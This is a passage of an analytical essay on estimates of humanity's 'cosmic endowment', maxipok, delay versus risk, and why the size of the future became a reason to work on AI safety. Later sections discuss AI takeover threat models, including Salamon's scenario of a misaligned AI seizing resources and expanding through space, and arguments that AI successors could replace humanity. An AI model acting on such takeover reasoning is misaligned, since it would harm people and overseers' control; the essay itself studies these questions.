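Armstrong and Sandberg mainly wanted to show that Tipler's point about the absence of alien probes applies to other galaxies too. They ran their calculation backwards and found that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99% of light speed, with a start five billion years ago, the number is 388 million. No probes seem to have arrived, perhaps because civilizations like ours are extremely rare, in which case the endowment is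 probably ours to use. Or perhaps something usually stops civilizations before they spread, and it may stop us too. The ease of launching probes supports the case for a huge future, but it also makes this second possibility more worrying.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that the universe may contain many fast-expanding civilizations, which he calls "grabby aliens". If so, a commenter argued under the LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, humanity would run into its neighbours' borders long before it reached the limit set by cosmic expansion. Another commenter guessed that the estimate should be divided by a thousand, which would still leave 10⁵⁵ of 10⁵⁸ lives.

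An empty-looking sky is weaker evidence against such neighbours than it seems. Ord explains why, drawing on work by the physicist S. Jay Olson on how expanding civilizations would look from far away. If space were not expanding, the first light from a civilization that started a billion light-years away would take a billion years to reach us. If the civilization spread at half the speed of light, its frontier would be halfway here by then, and at 99% of light speed it would be 99% of the way here. Astronomers would therefore have hardly any warning of the fastest expanders, which would take the largest share of the galaxies. A civilization that exists today could compete with us for some galaxies from as far away as 33 billion light-years, twice the radius of the affectable universe.

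Alien civilisations would also change what is lost if humanity dies out, because they would settle many of the galaxies that would otherwise stay empty. The loss would then depend on whether their lives would be better or worse than those of our descendants.

### From stars to lives

The smallest estimate counts only lives on Earth. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. The population figure is cautious, since it is only about an eighth of the present population, but the billion years assumes that humanity lasts as long as the planet stays habitable.

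Bostrom's 2003 figures were for the Virgo Supercluster, which he assumed has 10¹³ stars. With ten billion people around an average star, 10²³ biological humans could live there at once. For digital minds, he used Bradbury's figure of 10⁴² operations per second from each star and allowed 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settlement would lose 10³⁸ lives. This figure is a rate, so it is not directly comparable with the totals he published later.

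The best-known totals come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the LessWrong post reproduces. For biological people, he supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. That is 10¹⁶ lives per planet, at a century per life. The more optimistic count of reachable stars, which assumes ships travel at 99% of light speed, is about 10²⁰. This gives 10¹⁹ planets and a total of 10³⁵ lives. He thought this far too low, because a civilization could take apart uninhabitable planets to build better ones, or house people inside rotating cylinders, which would add many powers of ten.

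For digital minds, he imagines computers that run on all of a star's light and use close to the minimum energy per bit that physics allows. At room temperature, Landauer's principle puts that minimum at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ joules per second, enough for about 10⁴⁷ operations per second. Multiplying by 10²⁰ stars and a typical stellar lifetime of about 10¹⁸ seconds gives 10⁸⁵ operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, equates this total with 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. That allows 10²⁷ operations for each life, or a few times 10¹⁷ per second for a hundred years.

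| Bostrom's estimate | Calculation | Result | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only (2013) | 10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years | 10¹⁶ lives | Humanity lasts as long as the Earth is habitable |
| Supercluster, biological (2003) | 10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people | 10²³ people at a time | An average star can support ten billion people |
| Supercluster, digital (2003) | 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ per brain | 10³⁸ minds at a time | Bradbury's figure for the computing power of a star |
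| Reachable universe, biological (2014) | 10²⁰ stars × 1/10 × 10¹⁶ lives | 10³⁵ lives | One star in ten has a usable planet |
| Reachable universe, digital (2014) | 10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations per second × 10¹⁸ seconds ÷ 10²⁷ per life | 10⁵⁸ lives | Computers run near the physical limit, and the minds on them are conscious |

The last two rows cover the same stars, so the difference of 23 powers of ten comes entirely from how a civilization uses them. Ship speed matters much less, since travelling at half the speed of light reduces the number of reachable galaxies by a factor of 36. Even if nobody left the Milky Way, the digital estimate would be above 10⁴⁹.

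The count of 10²⁰ stars is, if anything, low. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for the visible universe, 5 × 10²² stars in 1.7 × 10¹¹ bright galaxies, imply about 3 × 10¹¹ stars per galaxy. Multiplying by 4.13 billion galaxies gives about 10²¹ stars. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, gives 4 × 10²⁰ stars and uses the old figure of 10⁴² operations per second to reach 10⁵⁴ years of healthy life. It describes its method as "extreme handwaving". Its inputs for the brain multiply to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would allow 10²⁶ minds per star, but the entry gives 10²⁵.

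Physics would allow far more than 10⁵⁸ lives if a civilization saved its fuel until the universe had cooled, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Ord calculates that the background temperature will reach its minimum after about 1.4 trillion years, when the same energy would power roughly 10³⁰ times as much computing as at today's background temperature. Bostrom cites a limit of 10¹²¹ operations if a civilization saves all the mass-energy within reach and uses it then, which is enough for 10⁹⁴ lives at 10²⁷ operations each. Ord treats the gain from waiting as an upper bound, because hardware may never work reliably at such temperatures, and he notes that some physicists have questioned whether waiting would help at all.

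### A mismatch in the 2013 figures

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom gave a different digital estimate of at least 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life, "or 10⁷¹ basic computational operations". These two figures are inconsistent. He assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, so 10⁷¹ operations would support 10⁵⁴ *seconds* of life, or about 3 × 10⁴⁶ years. A reader who noticed this might conclude that Bostrom had overstated the size of the future by a factor of thirty million.

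His notes give enough detail to redo the sum:

1. Light can reach galaxies up to 4.74 billion parsecs away, or about 15.5 billion light-years. A sphere of that radius has a volume of 1.3 × 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
2. Ordinary matter has an average density of 4.55 × 10⁻²⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, so the sphere contains 6 × 10⁵¹ kilograms of it.
3. Bostrom applies a factor of about 100 to get from ordinary matter to stars. That leaves 6 × 10⁴⁹ kilograms, or 3 × 10¹⁹ stars like the Sun.
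4. At 10⁴² operations per second, each star can run 10²⁵ minds. Over 5 billion years, all the stars together give 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ years of life.

The life-years are therefore right, and the mistake is in the number of operations. Multiplying 3 × 10¹⁹ stars by 10⁴² operations per second and by the 1.6 × 10¹⁷ seconds in 5 billion years gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸. Multiplying years of life by operations per *second* gives 10⁷¹, so Bostrom probably left out the number of seconds in a year. Nothing else in the paper depends on the 10⁷¹ figure. His biological estimate of 10³⁴ life-years also holds up: if one star in a thousand has a planet with a billion people for a billion years, the total is 3 × 10³⁴.

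The figure of 5 billion years is harder to defend. Bostrom assumes that no new stars form, but according to Ord, reaching half of the accessible galaxies takes about 30 billion years even at the speed of light. Many stars like the Sun would have burnt out before anyone arrived. Small red stars burn for trillions of years and new stars will keep forming for a long time, so there would still be starlight to collect, though probably from dimmer stars than those used in the estimate.

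If each life lasts a century, the 2013 total of 10⁵⁴ life-years is about 10⁵² lives. A year later, Bostrom's estimate was 10⁵⁸ lives. Nearly all of the increase comes from the computing power he expects from a star, which rose from 10⁴² to 10⁴⁷ operations per second. This change in an engineering assumption multiplied the estimated future population by about a hundred thousand, while changes to the astronomy had a much smaller effect.

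### Whether digital minds would be conscious

The digital estimates depend on emulated people being conscious. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would have conscious experiences. Many philosophers of mind accept this, but others think that consciousness needs a living brain or some physical process that ordinary computers lack. If those others are right, emulated people would have no experiences, and the estimate of lives for the reachable universe would fall from 10⁵⁸ to 10³⁵.

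This doubt has less effect on the expected number of lives. Someone who gives digital consciousness only a 1% chance still expects 10⁵⁶ lives from a future that would contain 10⁵⁸ if digital minds were conscious. The arithmetic is correct, but the result comes entirely from a possibility that this person thinks is almost certainly false.

The computing power of a brain is uncertain too. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* gives one estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, which Moravec extrapolated from a piece of the retina, and another of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Using 10¹⁴ instead of 10¹⁷ would make the estimated digital population about a thousand times larger. If an emulation had to copy the chemistry inside each synapse, the population would be smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

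One of the LessWrong commenters objected that Bostrom's method divides the available computing power by the needs of one human brain, as if the future would consist of very many people much like us. Digital minds could be practically immortal, could copy themselves, and might feel pleasure and pain far beyond the human range. Some might live in swarms with no clear boundaries between individuals. A count of "human lives" would be a poor measure of how good such a future was. The commenter accepted that the future could be huge but thought that putting a number on it suggested more knowledge than anyone has. This seems right about the exact powers of ten. The objection does not affect the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, because that estimate counts people, and we have some idea of what their lives are like.

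### Potential and expected numbers

Each figure is how many lives there could be if humanity survived, spread as far as possible and used the resources it found to support as many people as it could. An expected number accounts for the chance that this doesn't happen. Greaves and colleagues, for instance, reduced a potential 10¹⁷ lives on Earth to an expected 10¹⁴ by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting long enough for them.

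*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates the expected number of future lives, taking space settlement and digital minds into account. The estimate is around 10³⁰ lives, measured in human equivalents, which is more than a billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived. Most of these lives come from scenarios in which humanity lasts for millions or billions of years, settles other stars and consists almost entirely of digital people. When Newberry was extremely pessimistic about those scenarios, the estimate fell only to 10²⁸.

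The gap between 10³⁰ and 10⁵⁸ is much too wide to come from ordinary doubts about survival. If the expected number of lives is 10³⁰, the probability of a future with 10⁵⁸ lives can be at most 10³⁰ ÷ 10⁵⁸ = 10⁻²⁸, which is lower than the chance of a fair coin landing heads 90 times in a row. Anyone who gave such a future one chance in a trillion would expect at least 10⁴⁶ lives. Bostrom considers giving his estimate of 10⁵² lives a 1% chance of being correct, which alone would add 10⁵⁰ lives to the expected number.

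So people who agree on the astronomy, and even on the likely fate of humanity this century, can still disagree by twenty powers of ten about the expected number of future lives, because they assign different probabilities to the very largest futures. Those futures depend on whether emulated people would be conscious, whether computers could run near the physical limit, and whether a civilization would want to fill galaxies with them. People can argue about each condition, but there are no past cases from which to estimate whether the chance of all three together is nearer to one in a hundred or to 10⁻²⁸.

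## Why reducing risk was ranked above speeding up progress

The large estimates of how many people could live in the future first looked like a reason to hurry. Ćirković wanted humanity to start settling space early, and Bostrom's 2003 paper begins with a similar argument. It estimates that each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential digital lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Even if only biological people count, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second. On this reckoning, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could, so it seems a utilitarian should put everything into faster technological progress.

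Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should take priority over speeding up progress. Delay loses only part of the future's value if space settlement eventually happens, but an existential catastrophe before then would prevent settlement and lose the whole future.

### Delay against risk

Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He did not show his calculation, but it can be reconstructed by assuming that the galaxies stay usable for T years and support lives at a constant rate. A delay of d years then loses a fraction d/T of the total lives, while raising the probability of survival by Δp gains a fraction Δp of that total. The two are equal when d = Δp × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a low T of one billion years gives a delay of 0.01 × 10⁹ = 10 million years.

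This comparison does not depend on how many lives the future could hold. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so at 10²⁹ lives per second the future holds 3 × 10⁴⁵ lives. One per cent of that is 3 × 10⁴³, the same number that ten million years of delay would lose. At ten trillion lives per second, both numbers shrink by the same factor, so one per cent of the future still equals ten million years of delay. Someone who thinks digital minds could never be conscious therefore has just as much reason to rank safety above speed. The size of the future does matter when we compare risk reduction with other causes, such as curing malaria.

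Ord reaches a similar answer by counting the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach, whereas Bostrom considered unused starlight. The radius of the affectable universe is 16.5 billion light-years and shrinks by about one light-year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the proportional loss of volume is three times as large. That is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, per year, which Ord rounds to one in five billion. At that rate it takes about 50 million years to lose 1%, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of about that length.

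In absolute terms, each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or thousands of stars every second. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, grants that this might seem to call for a "grand strategy of haste", but he argues that the proportion is what matters. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of survival by one part in five billion, or if it improves what civilization achieves in each galaxy by the same fraction. This doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, since a billion years of delay would lose about 20% of the galaxies.

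Both losses happen at once, so they should be added. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the future to unused starlight and a fifth of a billionth to receding galaxies, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would make up for a delay of about 8 million years. Nobody is proposing a delay that long. A ten-year delay would make up for its losses if it lowered existential risk by about one in 80 million.

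*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses this comparison against technology leaders who want to rush towards an AI utopia. It argues that humanity might lose a galaxy for each year of delay but could lose the cosmos through extinction. It recommends slow development until the existential risk is negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. The comparison would support even more caution, since at Ord's rate, removing a risk of 0.001% would be worth 50,000 years of delay.

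Waiting can be dangerous too, so this does not mean we should wait 50,000 years. Suppose humanity faces a one-in-a-million risk of extinction every year from other causes, and a new technology would end that risk. For each year without the technology, the expected loss from that risk is then about 5,000 times the loss from galaxies becoming unreachable. The comparison is therefore a good reason to base the timing on risk, but it doesn't show whether going slower is safer.

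### Whether faster progress helps at all

So far I have treated earlier settlement as a small gain. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord shows that whether it is a gain at all depends on how humanity ends. He graphs the value of humanity at each moment against time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left.

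Suppose humanity speeds up progress by one year. If its end date is fixed, for instance by the death of the Sun, it skips a year at its present level and gets an extra year at its final level, so the gain is roughly the difference between the two. But if the end comes at a certain stage of development, such as the invention of a weapon that soon kills everyone, the end also arrives a year earlier, and the only net effect is that humanity loses a year at its present level. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer. The essay argues that historical evidence of how much progress has improved people's lives isn't enough to establish that speeding it up is good, because that evidence can't show whether progress will also bring forward our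 end. It does not conclude that progress is bad.

Even in the favourable case, with a fixed end date, advancing progress is rarely as valuable as reducing risk. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, a gain of 1.25%. If humanity spends most of its time at a level of value far above today's, matching that gain would require advancing progress by 1.25% of humanity's whole lifespan, or 12,500 years if humanity lasts a million years, as is typical for a species. Ord thinks that advancing everything by just one year might take something like the entire effort of everyone alive for a year. Safety therefore ranks above speed even if humanity never settles space.

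These results apply to progress that is even across all fields. Real progress is uneven, and developing a vaccine or a safer reactor design sooner might well lower existential risk. But that would be a reason to speed up selected technologies rather than progress in general.

### The utilitarian slogan and maxipok

In 2003 Bostrom argued that, for utilitarians, "maximize expected aggregate utility" simplifies to "minimize existential risk". He thought many non-utilitarians should agree, provided that a significant part of what they value adds up across people and that they don't discount the future too steeply. He made an exception for those who care mainly about people alive now, since people alive now can benefit only from progress that arrives in their lifetimes.

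Ten years later Bostrom restated the advice as maxipok, a rule he had first proposed in 2002 and named after its aim of an "OK outcome". He addressed it to anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he called it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", because preventing catastrophe is not the only moral end. He defended the rule by arguing that altruism is scarce, so we shouldn't use it on projects that feel good but achieve little.

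He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some existential risk will always remain. For example, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever we do, and maximin would imply that we should enjoy ourselves as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok avoids this because it takes the probability of catastrophe into account.

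Maxipok goes further than the arithmetic about delay, which only supports putting safety ahead of speed. Under maxipok, safety comes before everything else one might do for the long-term future, including improving futures in which humanity would survive anyway.

### Trajectory changes

The philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out this gap in 2013. He distinguished the direct benefits of a good deed, such as curing a child's blindness, from two kinds of lasting effect. A deed may speed up development, or it may change the world's trajectory, the broad course of history. Edison mostly sped up development, because someone else would have invented the light bulb a little later if he hadn't. The framers of the US Constitution changed the trajectory, because the document could easily have been different and is now hard to alter.

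Beckstead thought Bostrom's argument plausibly supported ranking the prevention of catastrophe above speeding up development, but not above other trajectory changes. Extinction would be far worse than slightly worse social norms, but working to prevent it doesn't necessarily do more good, because that also depends on how tractable each problem is and how many people already work on it. He thought these factors favoured broad efforts, such as improving education and political institutions, though he left the question open.

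Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. More recent writers tend to use the term only for other ways of improving the long-term future. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an EA Forum post, uses it this way and also requires the effects to be "sticky".

In Ord's model, a permanent 1% improvement at every moment multiplies the value of the future by 1.01, as does a 1% proportional rise in the chance of survival. The comparison between them again doesn't depend on how long or large the future is. But the improvement counts as permanent only if nobody would have made it later anyway. If our descendants would have made it in 200 years, we gain only 200 years of benefit. Preventing extinction easily meets this condition, because nobody would be left to reverse an extinction.

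Bostrom replied to Beckstead that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term covers being stuck forever in a radically bad state. He conceded that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they vary continuously, one needs a more complicated calculation.

### When maxipok gives the wrong answer

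Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supplies that calculation and argues against maxipok. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. P₀ and K₀ are their values if we waste our time and money, and P₁ and K₁ their values if we take some action. Counting a catastrophic future as worth nothing, the action adds

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

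The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of survival. The rest is its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good survival would be.

The paper applies this to an imaginary choice. Terrorists can make bioweapons that would kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making every later time 5% less valuable. If K₀ is 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government is still the better choice under maxipok, even though it lowers the expected value from 99 to 95.

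With these numbers, the government would be worth having only if the bioweapons posed at least a 5% risk. The example depends on the harm being permanent. If people overthrew the authoritarian government after a thousand years, the loss would be a tiny fraction of a future lasting millions of years, and maxipok would be right.

Maxipok would also be right if K could hardly change. An assumption the paper calls "Dichotomy" would guarantee this. Under Dichotomy, possible futures cluster around two values, one near zero and one very high, with little in between, and nothing we do can move them out of those clusters. We could then only make the good cluster more likely. Forethought considers three defences of Dichotomy and rejects them all.

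One defence, suggested by Bostrom, is that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best course over time. Forethought's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A subtler version of the defence is that once people are rich enough, spending more on themselves brings them almost no benefit, so even a weak wish to do good would determine how they spend most of their wealth. But some people might keep wanting more galaxies for themselves, and others might sincerely devote theirs to worshipping the wrong god.

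A commenter under *Against Maxipok*, the paper's summary on the EA Forum, offers some support for convergence, arguing that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right should come to agree as they pool their evidence. The commenter says this fails for people with fixed aims. If I want to help chickens and you want to help cows, more information won't make us agree.

Another defence holds that value has a ceiling, an idea that also appeals to people who want to avoid fanaticism. Most of us would not give up a world of a hundred billion people living wonderfully happy, free and peaceful lives for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. If such a world is already close to the ceiling, many of the futures in which we survive may be too. But the ceiling has to be in a convenient place, low enough for most surviving civilizations to get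 near it and high enough that we aren't near it already.

Parfit was also troubled by an asymmetry: even if goodness has a ceiling, badness has no matching floor, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. A civilization could fill all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach with suffering. If the best possible future is worth little more than one happy solar system, even a one in 10²² chance of that outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A believer in the ceiling might then have reason to promote extinction, which is the reverse of maxipok. The commenter who defended convergence replies that beings with lives worse than death would usually end them, but this assumes that whoever was in charge would let them.

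The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all the others. Forethought calls this hypothetical best use "valorium". If it produced more than a thousand times as much value as other likely uses, a civilization that made something else would achieve almost nothing by comparison. The fact that almost every arrangement of matter is worthless is poor evidence for this view, because people can produce rare arrangements deliberately, as they do when they build cars. People's reports of their own lives are better evidence. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. Forethought stays agnostic, which seems right given how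 far one has to extrapolate from human experience.

The paper's more general objection applies even if valorium exists. Different groups may divide up space, and the first division could last because distance may make each star system easy to defend. If groups that make valorium hold 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value. We could then improve the future by a few per cent by influencing how resources are divided, without preventing any catastrophe.

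This argument depends on there being only a small number of groups. If there were a vast number of them, as one commenter points out, the differences between territories would average out and the total would be hard to change. Surviving until the division would then matter most, broadly in line with maxipok.

Someone might also defend maxipok by claiming that the effects of anything short of catastrophe fade over time. Forethought replies that advanced AI could make institutions permanent, because a digital enforcer can copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored backups. It thinks such lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. It adds that if only extinction had lasting effects, the right rule would be to keep some civilization of human origin going. That rule would do little to support work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people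 intend, since AI systems that killed everyone could carry on a civilization themselves.

### What survives of the rule

Another commenter on the forum replies that a rule of thumb can't be false, and can only give good advice more or less often than its rivals. Forethought tests the stricter claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. The commenter doubts that Bostrom would have accepted this claim, and suggests that maxipok needs only a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the lock-ins that would predictably move us away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes.

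I think this reply succeeds against the world-government example, since a single failure is no reason to drop a rule. It is less convincing against the division of space, where middling results would be common if a few groups shared the resources. Maxipok also has a practical advantage that the formula leaves out. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should last forever.

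Forethought would widen the priority to "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Its examples include the rights of digital minds and the governance of space. At Ord's rate of loss, a delay would have to last about five million years to lose 0.1% of the future's value, so this wider rule gives no more support to haste than maxipok does. Some of the paper's proposals would slow progress, such as postponing AI that matches people's general abilities and temporarily banning the settlement of space or the acquisition of its resources, so that people have longer to decide what to do with them.

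## How the size of the future became a reason to work on AI

The comparison between risk and delay treats all existential catastrophes alike. A plague that killed everyone would destroy the same future as a badly built AI, so someone who accepts maxipok still has to choose which danger to work on. In 2002 Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence only fourth among the likely causes of extinction. By 2014 he had written a book about it and a small research field had formed around the problem, partly because people expected AI to be very powerful and to arrive this century. The cosmic endowment added a reason that hardly applies to plagues or asteroids, which is that machines able to settle the galaxies for us could also do so for their own purposes.

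### The gateway and the threat

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case early on. Its researcher Anna Salamon opened the institute's 2009 conference with a talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, on what would happen if AI systems began to design ever more intelligent successors. She argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal would do better with more intelligence, matter and energy, so it would improve itself and then expand at close to the speed of light. An AI with a good goal would fill the universe with good things this way, but one with any other goal would take the universe from us, starting with the atoms in our bodies. Salamon doubted that an AI would keep us as trading partners, as some people hoped, because she thought it could design better ones.

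Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, an AI like this could also keep others from using the stars. After an asteroid, another intelligent species could evolve in the billion or so years that the Earth has left, or a civilization from elsewhere could settle the empty galaxies. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, the field's stock example, would prevent another species from evolving here and compete with any civilization from elsewhere. The solar collectors and self-copying probes that Armstrong and Sandberg described would work as well for its purpose as for ours.

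A civilization that cares about welfare could expand almost as fast as one that cares only about expansion. It could wait to make good lives until it had taken all the galaxies within reach, and the instructions for doing this would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. How those galaxies were used would therefore depend mostly on the goals of whoever set out first.

### Whether AI successors could have value of their own

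The argument so far assumes that a universe run by a misaligned AI, one with goals that people did not intend, would be nearly worthless. The best-known argument for this is *Value is Fragile*, in which Yudkowsky (2009) claimed that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the whole. Suppose an AI understood everything we value except our dislike of repetition. It might find the best experience and replay it for ever. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which does not reach somebody 90% similar to him. He concluded that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth".

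Others thought this argument undervalued the machines. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a response to Salamon's closing talk at the same conference, objects that she left out the value of future AIs, including the value of their lives to themselves. We value people above animals, and animals above plants, because of qualities such as sentience and understanding. An AI with these qualities to the same degree would deserve the same concern, and a superintelligence might deserve more. Shiller (2017) went further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, arguing that we would have a strong moral reason to replace our species with artificial beings whose lives were much better, if we could do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. This conclusion is hard to reject on the total view, which counts well-being regardless of whose it is.

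Yudkowsky thought a good future would look like a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he did not expect it to come about by accident, because a being can be good at achieving its goals without being curious or affectionate, and perhaps without being conscious. Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a world of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

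The two sides therefore agree that a conscious, flourishing AI would matter, but disagree about how likely a misaligned AI is to be like that. There is little evidence either way. Today's systems learn from a huge amount of human writing, which few people expected in 2009, and they may pick up more of our values than an AI built from scratch would. But a system could write like a person and feel nothing. *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (Christiano 2018) suggested that if alignment proved too hard, people might deliberately build an AI that would make a good successor, though they would have to know which AIs would qualify.

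The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be after one. Let v be the value of a universe that an AI took over, as a fraction of the value it would otherwise have had. Lowering the probability of takeover by Δp then gains an expected Δp × (1 − v) of the future's value. If v is 0, takeover is as bad as extinction by asteroid. If v is 0.9, it is a tenth as bad, and preventing an equally likely asteroid strike would do ten times as much good. If the AI filled the universe with suffering, v would be negative and takeover would be worse than extinction. If v were above 1, letting the AI take over would be better on the total view, although on most other moral views what it did to the people alive at the time would still be wrong.

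Mere uncertainty about v makes only a small difference. Someone who gives equal chances to v = 0 and v = 1 should value work against takeover half as much as Yudkowsky would, whereas other estimates in this subject differ by twenty powers of ten.

### Eight lives per dollar

In her closing talk in 2009, which MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists as *How much it matters to know what matters*, Salamon said that $100 of funding for the work, or half a day of somebody's time, would save something like 800 lives. Critics later quoted this as eight lives per dollar donated to the institute, but defenders replied that she had meant work on AI risk in general.

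The New Atlantis (2009), whose blogger covered the conference live and found the calculation silly, reported two of her inputs: a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected. Working backwards from her result gives the effect that a dollar must have had:

1. A 7% risk to 7 billion people is 0.07 × 7 × 10⁹ = 490 million expected deaths.
2. To save eight lives, a dollar has to lower the risk by 8 ÷ (7 × 10⁹), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.
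3. At that rate, $1 million lowers the risk by 0.11 percentage points, and about $61 million removes it completely.

The last figure is not credible. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went into reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 alone, and the people doing the work did not think they were nearly finished. In Salamon's defence, she was estimating the value of extra money when hardly anyone worked on the problem, and later money usually achieves less. But even then, nobody had measured how much a dollar of research lowered the risk. She told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also called the bargain robust, since a slower arrival of AI would reduce its value only about tenfold. Some years later she said that her estimate was lower but still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

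*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, an online post with a similar estimate, gives all its inputs. It assumes that AI poses a 10% risk and that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of researchers who did not yet take safety seriously but could be convinced. Each dollar then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ 10⁷ = 3 × 10⁻⁹. The post converts this into "a little over two" lives per dollar, but multiplying by 7 billion people gives 21. Its author doubted even the lower number. Researchers have since published far more than a hundred papers on AI safety but don't seem to have become less worried.

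Neither estimate depends on the cosmic endowment, because both count only people already alive. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) makes a more careful argument of the same kind. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national output every year. Jones adds that the right amount depends on how effective the spending is, which is again unknown.

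### What the larger future adds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined the estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives with a long account of how an AI might acquire goals nobody wanted. He ends the book by saying that our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", is to reduce existential risk and reach "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment".

Philosophers then used the size of the future in a cost-effectiveness estimate. In an early draft of their paper on strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill assumed an expected 10¹⁵ future people, based on a 1% chance that civilization would last another billion years. They called this estimate conservative. Settling 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems for a billion years would give 10²⁴ people, so a one-in-a-billion chance of that would add another 10¹⁵ to the expected number.

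The published version uses a range of population estimates and applies them to AI. It assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next century, which is well below the 5% that the median machine-learning researcher in one survey gave to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. It also assumes that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes. Together these give the reduction of 0.001% that Greaves and colleagues use in their example. The results can be set beside antimalarial bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100:

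| People counted | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety spending |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (those alive now) | 0.008 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |

The last three rows come from Greaves and MacAskill. The first of these applies their assumptions to the present population and finds that AI safety does about a third as much good as bednets. Their case for AI safety over bednets therefore depends on the size of the future, unlike Salamon's. Her assumed reduction in risk per dollar was about 100,000 times theirs, and they make up the difference by counting future people. However, the result for the present population depends on their low figure for the risk. If the risk were 5% instead of 0.1%, AI safety would save 0.4 lives per $100 and beat bednets even without counting future people.

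With 10¹⁴ future people, $1 billion would only have to lower the risk by one part in 400 million to do as much good as the same amount spent on bednets. But the spending could instead raise the risk, for example by drawing more talent into building powerful AI.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

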